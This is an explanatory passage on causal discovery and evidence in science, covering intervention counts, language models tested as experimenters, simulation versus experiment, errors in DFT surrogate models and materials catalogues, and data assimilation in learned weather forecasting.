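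Timing is another clue, because causes come before their effects. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how to recover causal links from a network trained only to forecast a series of measurements. The method assumes, among other things, that the random disturbances are independent of each other and of the past. But timing alone isn't enough. A barometer's reading drops before a storm without causing it, and a learner without data on the air pressure itself could easily mistake the barometer for a cause.

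### Natural experiments

Sometimes an accident sets a condition almost at random. Researchers call this a natural experiment, although it is strictly observation, because no researcher sets the condition.

The physician John Snow used a natural experiment during London's cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets in the south of the city. One had recently moved its intake upstream, away from the sewage, while the other still drew polluted water from the Thames. Both served rich and poor households, and many residents did not know which company supplied them. Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses with the polluted water and 37 per 10,000 with the cleaner water.

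Natural experiments are especially useful for systems too large to control. In June 1991, the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put more than 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by about half a degree Celsius over the following year or so. The weather does not cause eruptions, which rules out one alternative explanation. But an El Niño was warming the Pacific at about the same time, and because scientists could not repeat the eruption in a year without one, they had to estimate how much of the cooling it had masked.

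A system that learns from historical records may have many natural experiments in its data. To use them, it has to identify the changes that happened by accident, which usually requires knowledge from outside the measurements, such as how London's water companies laid their pipes.

### How many experiments are needed

The engineer needed up to two interventions for two variables. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find every direct causal link among N variables, provided that researchers can randomise any number of variables at once. If they can randomise only one at a time, they may need N − 1. For 1,024 variables, the limits are 11 and 1,023 experiments respectively.

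Testing many pairs of variables at the same time reduces the number of experiments needed. Randomising A but not B shows whether A affects B, but randomising both gives no information about the link between them, because the experimenter has set each one separately. Each pair therefore needs at least one experiment that randomises one variable and not the other.

Researchers can number 1,024 variables from 0 to 1,023 in binary, using ten digits for each, and run one experiment per digit. In the first experiment they randomise every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables there is at least one experiment in which the researchers randomise one and leave the other alone.

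If the randomised variable does not directly affect the other, the influence may run the opposite way, or there may be no direct link. A round of plain observation then shows whether the two are still correlated after allowing for the remaining variables. Eberhardt and colleagues count this round as an experiment, so the total of 11 includes only ten interventions.

Limits on how many variables researchers can randomise together raise the total. If the limit is k, and k is less than half of N, the number needed in the worst case is

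(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k)

Identifying all the causal links among 1,024 variables takes up to 111 experiments if each experiment can randomise at most 32 variables. The worst case is a system in which every pair of variables is directly linked. When researchers can randomise only one variable at a time, choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not reduce the worst-case number.

These totals count designs, not individual trials. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent of each other, which in practice takes many repetitions. They also assume that the system has no hidden common causes, no selection bias and no feedback. A living cell can break all three assumptions. Unmeasured proteins may affect several of the genes under study, some cells die before anyone can measure them, and genes often regulate each other in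 loops. Biologists can suppress several genes at once, but Eberhardt and colleagues point out that suppressing a gene's activity isn't the same as randomising it.

Typical systems may be easier than the worst case. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) analyses networks with random links, in which researchers intervene on single variables chosen at random. The analysis allows hidden common causes but not feedback loops, and it assumes that each intervention detectably shifts everything downstream of it and nothing else. In densely connected networks, the expected share of links whose direction remains unknown or wrong shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In sparse networks the share need not shrink, but it varies less from one network to another as N grows.

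### Can passive training teach a system to experiment?

A system trained on a fixed dataset cannot intervene during training. In 2018, Pearl argued that such systems were therefore limited to seeing, the first level of his causal hierarchy. He wrote that if a system only optimises some property of the observed data, however sophisticated, "we are back to level-1 of the hierarchy".

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied that such a system could still learn how to experiment and then use that skill after training. They compared this to learning to be a scientist by reading about other people's experiments.

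One study used simulated systems of five variables with random causal links. An expert program first intervened on each variable, then used what it had found to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to predict the expert's actions from recordings, without acting itself. Variable D never affected variable E in the training systems, even indirectly.

The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D influenced E most strongly. It ran its own experiments, found the link and came close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In another test with ten variables, five of them marked as relevant, it correctly experimented on combinations it had never seen in training.

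Two further tests showed the limits of this ability. When the researchers replaced the experiments with plain observation, performance fell sharply, so the network still needed interventions to learn about each new system. It also depended on variety in its training data. The original recordings covered 1,277 possible causal structures. When they covered only 428, the network did less well on new structures, and when they covered 195, it did poorly.

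Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. In a text game, it could change an object's colour, shape or texture and find out whether being unique in that property earned a reward. One of the three properties was never the rewarded one in the four example games it saw. Chinchilla could still discover that this property was the rewarded one in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

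Explanations can also mislead agents. In a related test, the researchers trained agents on recordings in which the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the recordings did not show which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning either shape or texture later chose objects by the property mentioned. An explanation that named the wrong property would presumably have influenced their choices just as much.

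These results are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contained interventions and the agents made their own afterwards. They do show that passive training can teach more than correlations.

Pearl has changed his view. When Mackenzie (2023) interviewed him for *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* and asked whether AI programs were still at the first level, Pearl replied that the restrictions no longer held for systems trained on text, because text can contain information about interventions and what might have been. But he thought ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would not carry an answer over to a new problem with the same structure.

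In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested whether a network could carry over causal reasoning in this way. They created 59,049 artificial systems of four variables and described the results of interventions on them in a simple made-up language. For all but 1,000 of the systems, the training text also included answers to questions about what would have happened if something had been different. A transformer trained to predict this text answered such questions about the remaining 1,000 systems with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.24 for always giving the average answer.

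The researchers could also read the strengths of many causal links from the network's internal activity. In one example, they altered the activity to represent a different link, and the network's answers changed as the altered causal model predicted. This is better evidence that the network used a causal model than the readout alone.

The theorem still applies, because the results of interventions do not usually settle questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Here, though, every system followed the same kind of linear equation, so the network could learn how to reason about such systems from the answers given for the others. It had in effect learned the extra assumption it needed, which could lead it to wrong answers about a new system that followed different equations.

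Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, compares training on text from many contexts to the experimental method of varying one circumstance at a time to see what difference it makes. The comparison may help explain how models learn which words matter in a sentence. But writers don't choose their words at random, so this variation does not remove confounders the way a randomised experiment would.

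### How well language models experiment

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models a simulated machine and four objects, some of which could switch it on. Under the harder of two rules, the machine needed all of the right objects at once, and 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified those objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched someone else's tests. Both groups saw the same results, so the advantage came from how people used the evidence.

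GPT-5 found both the objects and the harder rule in 22 of 24 attempts, and the weakest language model succeeded in 1 of 24. Of the 51 people who chose their own tests, 34 found both. Samiei and colleagues conclude that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests.

In a harder test, Deb and colleagues asked models to map all the causal links among four to seven variables using small, noisy samples and a few interventions. They scored each answer by combining the share of its links that were correct with the share of true links it found. A classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for random guessing. Sonnet had scored 36.1% without any interventions, so the chance to experiment did not improve its answers.

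Newer models do much better on at least one such task. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could find the direct causes of an outcome with a limited budget for observations and experiments. The variables had meaningless names, so the models could not rely on remembered facts. An experimenter can tell a direct cause from one that acts through another variable by changing one variable while holding the others fixed.

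In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra ran such controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes every time. Two other models that ran them unprompted succeeded 60% and 53% of the time. Three models that had run none started running them when the researchers gave them a five-step procedure, and then succeeded 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more trouble collecting evidence than interpreting it. It found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when given data from controlled experiments, but in only 9 of 15 when the data came from experiments that let the other variables change. When it had to plan its own experiments, a budget 125 times as large raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but even then it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. It mostly used the budget to test more variables.

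Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute 94% of the errors in their main tests to poor experimental design, but that figure doesn't account for what the models could have learned from observation. When the researchers analysed the observations the models had already obtained, the share of errors due to missing evidence fell to 31%. In most of the other cases, the models had enough data but failed to analyse it. A simple program that used only observations found the right causes in all 300 of its trials. Observation works this well because the simulation records every variable, which rules out confounders, but real laboratories rarely have such a complete record.

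Successful prediction is also weaker evidence of causal knowledge than it may seem. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores agents separately on their predictions and on the causal mechanisms they propose. The agents work in a simulated laboratory, where they experiment on one crystal and predict how another will resonate.

None of the 2026 tests isolates the effect of passive training. Developers usually also train their models by rewarding successful actions, which lets the models learn from the results of their own interventions. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score shows that a language model can design good experiments in a small simulated system, but not whether it could have learned to do so from text alone.

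## Simulation and its errors

The crystals in CausaLab exist only in a computer program. An agent there can repeat a trial as often as its budget allows, but it can discover only how the program works. Whether its findings hold for real crystals depends on the equations the programmers chose.

### What a simulation computes

Most simulations of physical systems advance in small time steps. To simulate a ball dropped from 2 m, a program can move the ball at its current speed for one step, add the speed it gains from gravity in that time, and repeat until the ball reaches the floor. Steps of a tenth of a second give a fall time of 0.69 seconds, and steps of a hundredth give 0.644 seconds. Still shorter steps bring the result to 0.639 seconds, the exact solution of the equation of motion.

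A real table-tennis ball takes about 0.67 seconds because air slows it down. The program leaves out the air, so shorter steps don't fix its answer for this ball. The crudest run comes closer to 0.67 seconds than the exact solution does, because the error from its long steps partly cancels the error from leaving out the air.

Engineers call checking the calculation "verification" and checking against the real world "validation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), Eric Winsberg argues that the two can't be cleanly separated. Modellers sometimes choose equations whose flaws cancel the errors of the step-by-step calculation, as happened by luck with the ball. Validation also tends to be hardest where simulation is most useful, because people often simulate things they have few measurements of.

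In Bayes' rule, a simulation helps to supply P(D | H), the probability of a result D if a hypothesis H is true, but not D itself. A million runs of the program that leaves out air would not change the odds that air affects the fall, but accurately timing a few drops of a real table-tennis ball would.

Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, points out that a set of assumptions can contain information that nobody knows yet. In 1971, for example, the economist Thomas Schelling put squares of two colours on a chessboard and gave each a preference for neighbours of its own colour. Even a mild preference eventually produced a fully segregated board. The mathematician John von Neumann had promoted computers in physics for a similar reason. He noted that physicists ran many difficult experiments just to find facts that should, in principle, follow from theory.

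Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote that "a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it". But its results can be very reliable if those assumptions have been thoroughly tested against observations.

### Do experiments carry more weight?

Philosophers disagree about whether experiments are inherently better evidence than simulations. Morgan's *Experiments versus models* (2005) argues that they are, because an experiment uses the same material as the world outside. A laboratory colony of fruit flies still consists of flies, so whatever governs flies affects the colony too, including influences nobody has thought of.

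A mathematical model may surprise its builder, but in principle the builder can trace any result back to what went into the model. An experiment can also "confound", in Morgan's term, by producing a pattern that no existing theory explains. In one of her examples from economics, people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Economists first suspected a flaw in the experiments and kept changing the design, but the pattern persisted and they eventually accepted it as real.

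The philosopher Francesco Guala adds that experimenters don't need to know how their sample works. When Ernest Rutherford's team fired particles at gold foil, he could assume that the foil behaved like other gold without having to specify how gold behaves. To simulate the experiment, he would have had to specify the structure of the atom, which he was trying to discover. In the leading theory at the time, positive charge was spread throughout the atom, so a simulation based on it would have shown almost no particles bouncing back, however often he ran it.

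Parker (2009) argues in *Does matter really matter?* that a simulation is itself a material experiment because it involves running a physical machine. In her view, the value of a study depends on whether the thing studied resembles the target in the ways relevant to the question. A simulation of the solar system predicts the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. She and Winsberg point to small-scale physical models of the weather, which are made of the same material as the real atmosphere but can be less reliable than a good simulation.

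Experimenters also need to argue that what they learn from a sample applies to their target. Galileo rolled balls down slopes to learn about free fall, and Mendel grew peas to learn about heredity in general. Sharing a material with the target isn't enough to make a simulation an experiment on it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an engineer who simulates a silicon device on a computer with a silicon processor.

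Roush agrees that shared material does not explain why experiments are better than simulations, but she still argues that they are. Green jadeite looks more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, yet lavender jadeite is the better guide to its density because green and lavender jadeite are the same kind of mineral. She also objects that Parker and Winsberg compare simulations only with the experiments people can do. A good simulation may be better than a poor experiment, but that does not show that it would be better than an equally good experiment.

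That reply is sound but of limited practical help, since Roush accepts that scientists rarely face such an equal choice. They can instead ask how well others have tested the equations behind a simulation, and how accurately a computer can solve them. The equations for the planets' motion are very well tested, and computers can solve them very accurately. The equations for atoms are about as well tested, but computers can solve them exactly only in the simplest cases.

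### From quantum theory to surrogate models

The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, describes how electrons behave and therefore how atoms bond. A water molecule has ten electrons, each with three coordinates, so its full description depends on 30 coordinates. Storing that description on a grid with just ten points per coordinate would take 10³⁰ values.

Density functional theory (DFT) replaces this description with the electron density, the amount of electron at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, so the same grid needs 1,000 values. In principle, the density determines the electrons' lowest energy exactly. But nobody knows the full formula, or functional, for calculating the energy from the density, so physicists use approximations. A common one is PBE, named after its inventors' initials.

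DFT is still slow. According to Miret, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough*, its computing time grows as between the third and fifth power of the number of electrons, so a system with twice as many electrons takes 8 to 32 times as long. Researchers therefore train surrogate models on DFT results. These neural networks take the elements and positions of a material's atoms and predict the energies and forces DFT would give. Most calculate an energy for each atom from its neighbours within a few ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre) and add up these energies.

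To simulate a material at room temperature, a program uses the surrogate to calculate the force on every atom, moves the atoms through about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of simulated time, and repeats. Simulating 50 picoseconds, or 50 trillionths of a second, takes about 50,000 steps.

### Two sources of error

The error in an energy from a surrogate has two parts:

E(surrogate) − E(real) = [E(surrogate) − E(DFT)] + [E(DFT) − E(real)]

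More DFT data can shrink the first bracket, because the surrogate has more examples to match. The second bracket doesn't involve the surrogate, so training cannot change it. Each new DFT calculation repeats the same systematic error.

Training the surrogate to match density functional theory (DFT) more closely can increase its total error. Suppose DFT underestimates an energy by 0.10 electronvolts (eV), and the surrogate's result is 0.05 eV above the DFT value. The surrogate's result is then 0.05 eV too low. If more training made it match DFT exactly, its error would grow to 0.10 eV.

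*Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far DFT and several surrogates were from experimental values for simple molecules and solids. The table shows each method's typical (root-mean-square) error. r²SCAN is a newer approximation than PBE.

| Method | Spacing of atoms in crystals (Å) | Resistance to compression (GPa) | Energy to split a molecule into atoms (eV per atom) |
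|---|---|---|---|
| DFT with PBE | 0.08 | 16.5 | 0.18 |
| Surrogate trained on PBE | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.37 |
| Surrogate trained on r²SCAN | 0.03 | 11.5 | 0.43 |

For the spacing of atoms, the PBE surrogate was about as accurate as PBE itself, so more PBE calculations would hardly have helped. Switching to data from a better approximation cut the error by more than half. For the energies in the last column, however, the surrogate's error was twice that of DFT, probably because its training data consisted mostly of solids and contained few isolated atoms. More DFT data on isolated atoms should help there.

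### What a tenth of an electronvolt does

Small errors in energy can cause large errors in speed. For a reaction to happen, the atoms usually have to pass through an arrangement with higher energy, known as the barrier. The rate is roughly

k = A exp(−E / k_BT)

where E is the height of the barrier, T the absolute temperature, k_B Boltzmann's constant and A a factor that depends on the reaction. At 25 °C, k_BT is about 0.0257 eV. An error of 0.1 eV in the barrier therefore changes the predicted rate by a factor of exp(0.1/0.0257), or about 49. A reaction that really takes an hour would seem to take two days, or little more than a minute. At 1,000 K the same error changes the rate only about threefold.

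The barrier is a difference between two energies, so errors that affect both equally cancel, but not all errors do. Miret and colleagues cite errors of around 0.5 eV when a common version of DFT calculates how strongly molecules stick to metal surfaces. This sticking is the first stage of many industrial reactions. An error of that size in a barrier would change the rate at room temperature by a factor of nearly 300 million.

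The number of missing atoms in a crystal also depends exponentially on energy. *Accelerating point defect simulations using data-driven and machine learning approaches* (Mannodi-Kanakkithodi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes simple surrogates from 2014 that predict the energy needed to remove an oxygen atom from an oxide. Their predictions differed from DFT by about 0.2 eV on average, and by 0.39 eV for 18 oxides outside the training data. Even at 1,000 K, these errors would change the predicted number of missing atoms about 10-fold and 90-fold, not counting any error in DFT itself.

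A learner can sometimes reduce the error from DFT without new measurements. Miret and colleagues recommend training surrogates on coupled cluster theory, a more accurate quantum method that can be refined step by step towards the exact solution. But doubling the number of electrons makes its standard version 128 times slower, so until recently researchers could use it only for small molecules. Until coupled cluster data are plentiful, researchers have to compare a surrogate's predictions with measurements of a real sample to find out how wrong it is for a given material.

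### Testing surrogates against real minerals

Developers usually test surrogates against further DFT results, which doesn't measure the errors in DFT itself. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) instead compared surrogates with laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Most of the measurements were made under ordinary conditions, but 75 minerals were at extreme temperatures or pressures, and 50 had disordered structures, in which different elements share the same positions at random. The data also included stiffness measurements for another 100 minerals.

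The researchers tested six surrogates meant to work for almost any element. Each simulated the minerals for 50 picoseconds at the temperature and pressure of the original measurement. A simulation counted as a failure if it broke down or its results were off by more than 100%. The main tests took 36,500 processor-days.

Orb and MatterSim completed every simulation, SevenNet completed 97%, MACE 84%, M3GNet 7% and CHGNet 6%. A surrogate's accuracy on DFT energies and forces poorly predicted whether its simulations would finish. In M3GNet and CHGNet, the forces changed erratically when two atoms came very close, so an ordinary time step could throw the atoms apart.

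The four more stable surrogates had average density errors of up to about 10%, but practical work needs errors of no more than 2% or 3%. For disordered minerals, the errors were typically two to three times as large as under ordinary conditions. Mannan and colleagues also tested two newer models with far more training data. One of them, UMA, was trained on about 500 million structures, compared with about 1.5 million for several of the others. Both newer models completed all their simulations, but their density errors were still 5.3% and 6.9%.

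Mannan and colleagues also looked up DFT densities for ten minerals to see how much of this error came from DFT. These densities were off by 2.5% on average, compared with 5.2% for the four stable surrogates. The table shows four of the minerals, with densities in grams per cubic centimetre.

| Mineral | Measured | DFT | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz | 2.65 | 2.63 | 2.40 to 2.46 |
| Cinnabar | 8.17 | 7.38 | 6.11 to 7.07 |
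| Tungsten | 19.26 | 19.16 | 18.66 to 18.79 |
| Graphite | 2.28 | 2.18 | 2.24 to 2.28 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the DFT values are for absolute zero and the surrogates simulated room temperature, at which most solids are slightly less dense. But quartz expands by less than 1% over that range, so most of the error for quartz must come from the surrogates. For cinnabar, a mercury ore, the DFT density was almost 10% too low and the surrogates' densities were lower still. For graphite, the errors seem to have cancelled, since Orb matched the measured density and a surrogate closer to DFT would have done worse.

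Predictions of stiffness were much less accurate. Stiffness depends on how quickly the forces change as a material deforms, so a surrogate that gets the forces roughly right can still get the stiffness badly wrong. For resistance to stretching or squeezing along one axis, most of the stable surrogates were 20–25% off. Orb, which had the smoothest simulations, was more than 80% off on every measure of stiffness. Mannan and colleagues think this is because it predicts forces directly instead of calculating them from an energy. UMA was off by 77% for resistance to shearing, despite its large training set.

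For lead, the reported error in shear stiffness was −537%, which implies a negative stiffness, so the material would deform without any applied force. Density functional theory (DFT) was about 15% off for the same property, so the error came almost entirely from the surrogate model.

Some of the problem comes from the DFT data. The surrogates predicted bonds with oxygen relatively well, and oxides dominate the dataset most of them trained on. That dataset also includes a correction for iron, cobalt and several other metals, but only in compounds containing oxygen or fluorine. Energies for the same metal are therefore on two incompatible scales, which the network has to reconcile. More calculations made by the same rule would not remove the inconsistency.

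The six original surrogates date from 2021 to 2024, so their scores do not show how well the best models of late 2026 perform. The test also covers only natural minerals, not alloys, glasses or plastics.

### Calibrating surrogates on experiments

Kellner and colleagues used experimental data to estimate how far a surrogate's predictions are likely to be from reality. They trained five surrogates, each on results from a different version of DFT, and combined their predictions in a weighted sum:

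y = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here yᵢ is the prediction of surrogate i and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers compared the combined prediction with experimental values for 222 molecules and 44 solids, leaving out some that the surrogates could not handle. They fitted a range of plausible weights rather than a single set, making the range just wide enough to account for the errors they saw. For a new material, they calculate the answer with the best set of weights and with four alternative sets. If the answers differ widely, the prediction is uncertain.

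They then simulated 21 liquids, mostly molten metals, although the calibration had used only isolated molecules and solids. They left arsenic out of the density comparison because some of its simulations failed. For the rest, the best weights gave a typical error of 0.44 grams per cubic centimetre, the same as the best of the five surrogates, while the worst surrogate's error was 0.80. Calibration therefore did not make the density predictions more accurate than using the best surrogate alone.

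The predicted uncertainties were a useful warning, since the liquids with large uncertainties generally had large errors too. For molten salt, scandium and vanadium, the error bars on the arrangement of atoms looked too narrow, but earlier researchers had already reported problems with those measurements, and experiments used for calibration can also be wrong.

The simulations of liquid gallium also suggested what DFT gets wrong there. The liquid seems to contain two kinds of local arrangement, and the versions of DFT disagree mainly about how common each one is. The measured structure lay close to one end of the range.

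In its simplest form, the method takes about 25 times as long as using one surrogate, because it requires five simulations that each combine five networks. Kellner and colleagues eliminated almost all of the extra time by letting the networks share most of their weights and by estimating all the answers from a single simulation. They demonstrated the two shortcuts together on gallium.

However, the error bars do not reflect errors that all five surrogates share. Because the weights add up to 1, any weighting of five surrogates that predict the same energy gives that energy. The predicted uncertainty is then zero, even if all five are wrong. All five versions of DFT belong to the same broad family of approximations, so they may well share some errors.

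### The catalogues of predicted materials

The first surrogates to cover nearly the whole periodic table soon produced lists of more than a million possible materials. In 2022 M3GNet's developers used it to screen 31 million hypothetical crystals and found 1.8 million that might be stable. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million more from its GNoME system and singled out 381,000 as the most stable.

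A crystal counts as stable here if no other known compound, or mixture of compounds, with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy, usually at absolute zero. Stability in this sense doesn't show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful. M3GNet's failures in UniFFBench don't directly discredit its list, because screening involves finding the atoms' lowest-energy positions, not simulating their motion.

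But with so many candidates, even a small error rate produces many errors. If a screen wrongly passed 2% of about 30 million unstable crystals, it would add some 600,000 false entries, a third of a list of 1.8 million.

Chemists soon criticised the catalogues. In 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the GNoME list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Miret and colleagues cite this critique as a warning about relying on DFT data. The debate continued into late 2025, when *Nature* ran an article headed "AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?"

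According to DeepMind's original paper, other researchers had independently made 736 of the listed crystals. These confirm that the method can identify real materials, but they are a tiny share of the list and not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the rest are real. An automated laboratory called the A-Lab also set out to make predicted compounds, but chemists disputed how many of its products were new.

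In 2025 a team at Microsoft described MatterGen, which generates crystal structures with requested properties instead of screening a list. The researchers asked for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and colleagues made one of MatterGen's suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured resistance was 169 gigapascals, which was reasonably close. But in the real crystal, tantalum and chromium share the same positions at random, while the predicted one had them in a regular pattern. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the material was a disordered compound that other chemists had reported in 1972.

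Some researchers start from measurements instead. In *Data-Driven Materials Science*, Cole describes software that extracts experimental results from scientific papers. Her group has used it to build 12 datasets, each with 20,000 to 720,000 records. These data are messier than calculated data and leave out most failed experiments, but they include effects that a calculation on an isolated molecule would miss. Cole counts new light-absorbing dyes for solar cells as the approach's most successful result.

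## Weather forecasting, which combines observation and simulation

Weather services combine simulation and measurement continually, using new measurements to correct a running simulation of the atmosphere several times a day, whereas materials researchers usually run a simulation first and compare it with measurements later. Decades of these corrected weather simulations now serve as training data for machine-learning models, many of which predict the weather better than the simulation does.

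### Scattered and uneven measurements

A forecast has to start from the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every height around the globe, but measurements cover little of that. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026, *WeatherNext 3*) trained Google's newest forecaster, WeatherNext 3, using data from about 5,000 airport weather stations, about 15,000 other stations (mostly in Europe and North America) and about 3,000 reports an hour from ships and buoys. Spread evenly over the world's land, the 20,000 stations would still be about 85 km apart, and they only measure conditions near the ground.

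Balloons, aircraft and satellites observe the air above the surface. Balloons are few, and aircraft mostly keep to busy routes. Satellites cover nearly the whole globe but measure radiation rather than temperature. The microwaves that oxygen emits, for instance, depend on the temperature throughout a thick layer of air, so many different temperature profiles give the same reading.

Observations also vary in quality. A thermometer beside a warm wall reads too high every day, and a satellite sensor may drift as it ages. A network trained on the raw numbers has to learn these errors as well as the weather.

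### Data assimilation step by step

Weather services handle these problems with data assimilation, which means correcting a running simulation with incoming measurements, each weighted by its reliability. Suppose the simulation predicts 20 °C for a town at noon, with a typical error of 2 degrees. The town's thermometer then reads 23 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. The weight of the reading depends on the squares of the two errors:

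w = 2² / (2² + 1²) = 4/5

The forecast gets the remaining 1/5, so the combined estimate is

1/5 × 20 + 4/5 × 23 = 22.4 °C

If the two errors are independent and average to zero, the squared error of the combination is (1 − w)² × 4 + w² × 1. This is smallest at w = 4/5, where it equals 0.8. The typical error is √0.8, or about 0.9 degrees, which is smaller than that of either source alone. A plain average of 21.5 °C would have a typical error of 1.1 degrees, worse than the thermometer by itself. If the errors are also bell-shaped, Bayes' rule with the forecast as the prior gives the same 22.4 °C.

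The simulation restarts from 22.4 °C and runs until the next reading arrives. Its error grows in the meantime, and then the service repeats the correction.

A reading can also improve the estimate for a place that has no thermometer. Suppose the forecast errors in the next valley are as large as the town's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them. The town's reading was 3 degrees above its forecast, so the service raises its estimate of the valley's temperature by 3 × (0.5 × 4) / (4 + 1), or 1.2 degrees. The estimate's typical error falls from 2 degrees to about 1.8.

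Real systems adjust millions of numbers together. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a method called 4D-Var, which searches for the starting state that best fits both the previous forecast and all the measurements from a period of several hours. To use a satellite reading, the program calculates what radiation the simulated atmosphere would emit and compares it with what the satellite recorded. For the single town, the search would minimise

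(x − 20)² / 4 + (x − 23)² / 1

and would again arrive at 22.4.

The method relies on good estimates of the errors. If the thermometer always reads 1 degree too high and nobody knows it, this error makes the combined estimate 0.8 degrees too high.

### Reanalysis and the forecasters trained on it

A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather made by data assimilation. Most learned forecasters train on ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis, which goes back to 1940 and describes the global atmosphere every hour on a grid with points about 31 km apart. ECMWF used one fixed version of its physical model throughout, so upgrades to the model don't show up as changes in the weather. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that the physical relationships in the model fill the gaps between observations, and that learned forecasters pick up those relationships from the data.

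During training, a network typically receives the reanalysis for two moments six hours apart and learns to predict the reanalysis for six hours after the second. To forecast ten days ahead, it repeats this step 40 times, using its own predictions as input. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), ECMWF trained its learned forecaster, AIFS, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and then on its more recent operational analyses, each of which is the result of data assimilation for one moment. At six-hour intervals, the 40 years of ERA5 data contain only about 58,000 snapshots of the atmosphere. AIFS has run operationally since February 2025.

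Forecasting models trained this way inherit the errors of the reanalysis. Rasp and colleagues note that these errors are especially well known for rain and surface temperature. Most of these models also start each forecast from an analysis that a physical model helped to produce. Shipway, Bain and colleagues therefore describe most learned forecasting models as indirect blends of data science and physics in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026).

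Learned forecasters can still beat the physical model because they are trained on a reanalysis, which contains measurements that a forecast could not have used. Suppose the physical model always makes the town 2 degrees too cold a day ahead. With the weights above, the thermometer reading removes four-fifths of this error, leaving the reanalysis 0.4 degrees too cold. A network trained to predict the reanalysis learns this smaller error instead of the full 2 degrees. Surrogates trained on density functional theory lack this advantage because their training data contain no measurements. Learned forecasters also lack it in places far from any measurement, where the reanalysis keeps the model's full error.

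Errors in the starting state are a separate problem. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that a better model could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and a better starting state could extend them by four or five. It also reports that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations.

### Scores against operational systems

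Many weather services issue ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start or develop slightly differently. Researchers often score them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = mean |xᵢ − y| − ½ mean |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are members of the ensemble and y is what happened. The first term is the members' average distance from y. The second improves the score as the members spread out, so an ensemble does best when its spread matches the real uncertainty. For a single forecast, the score is the size of the error.

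The table shows how much lower WeatherNext 3's scores were than those of three other forecasting systems. ENS is ECMWF's physical ensemble, AIFS ENS v2 is ECMWF's learned ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 is Google's previous model. The AIFS comparison covers six weeks in July and August 2026, and the others cover 2024.

| Quantity | Rival | Checked against | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | ENS | Stations left out of training | Up to 40% |
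| Temperature near the ground | WeatherNext 2 | Stations left out of training | Up to 30% |
| Rain | ENS and WeatherNext 2 | Satellite-based estimates | Up to 60% |
| Rain | ENS and WeatherNext 2 | US radar | Up to 30% |
| Rain | ENS and WeatherNext 2 | Rain gauges | Up to 10% |
| Upper air, first week | AIFS ENS v2 | Each system's own type of analysis | About 10% |

The gains are largest for the first few days of the forecast. For rain, they depend heavily on which measurements the forecasts are checked against. The satellite-based estimates were also part of WeatherNext 3's training data. The gain is smallest when forecasts are checked against rain gauges, which were not used in training.

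Comparisons with raw physical forecasts also exaggerate the practical advantage of AI models, because weather services usually correct those forecasts statistically before issuing them. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, measured the effect for temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% lower than ECMWF's raw physical ensemble, while a simple statistical correction lowered the ensemble's own CRPS by 14%.

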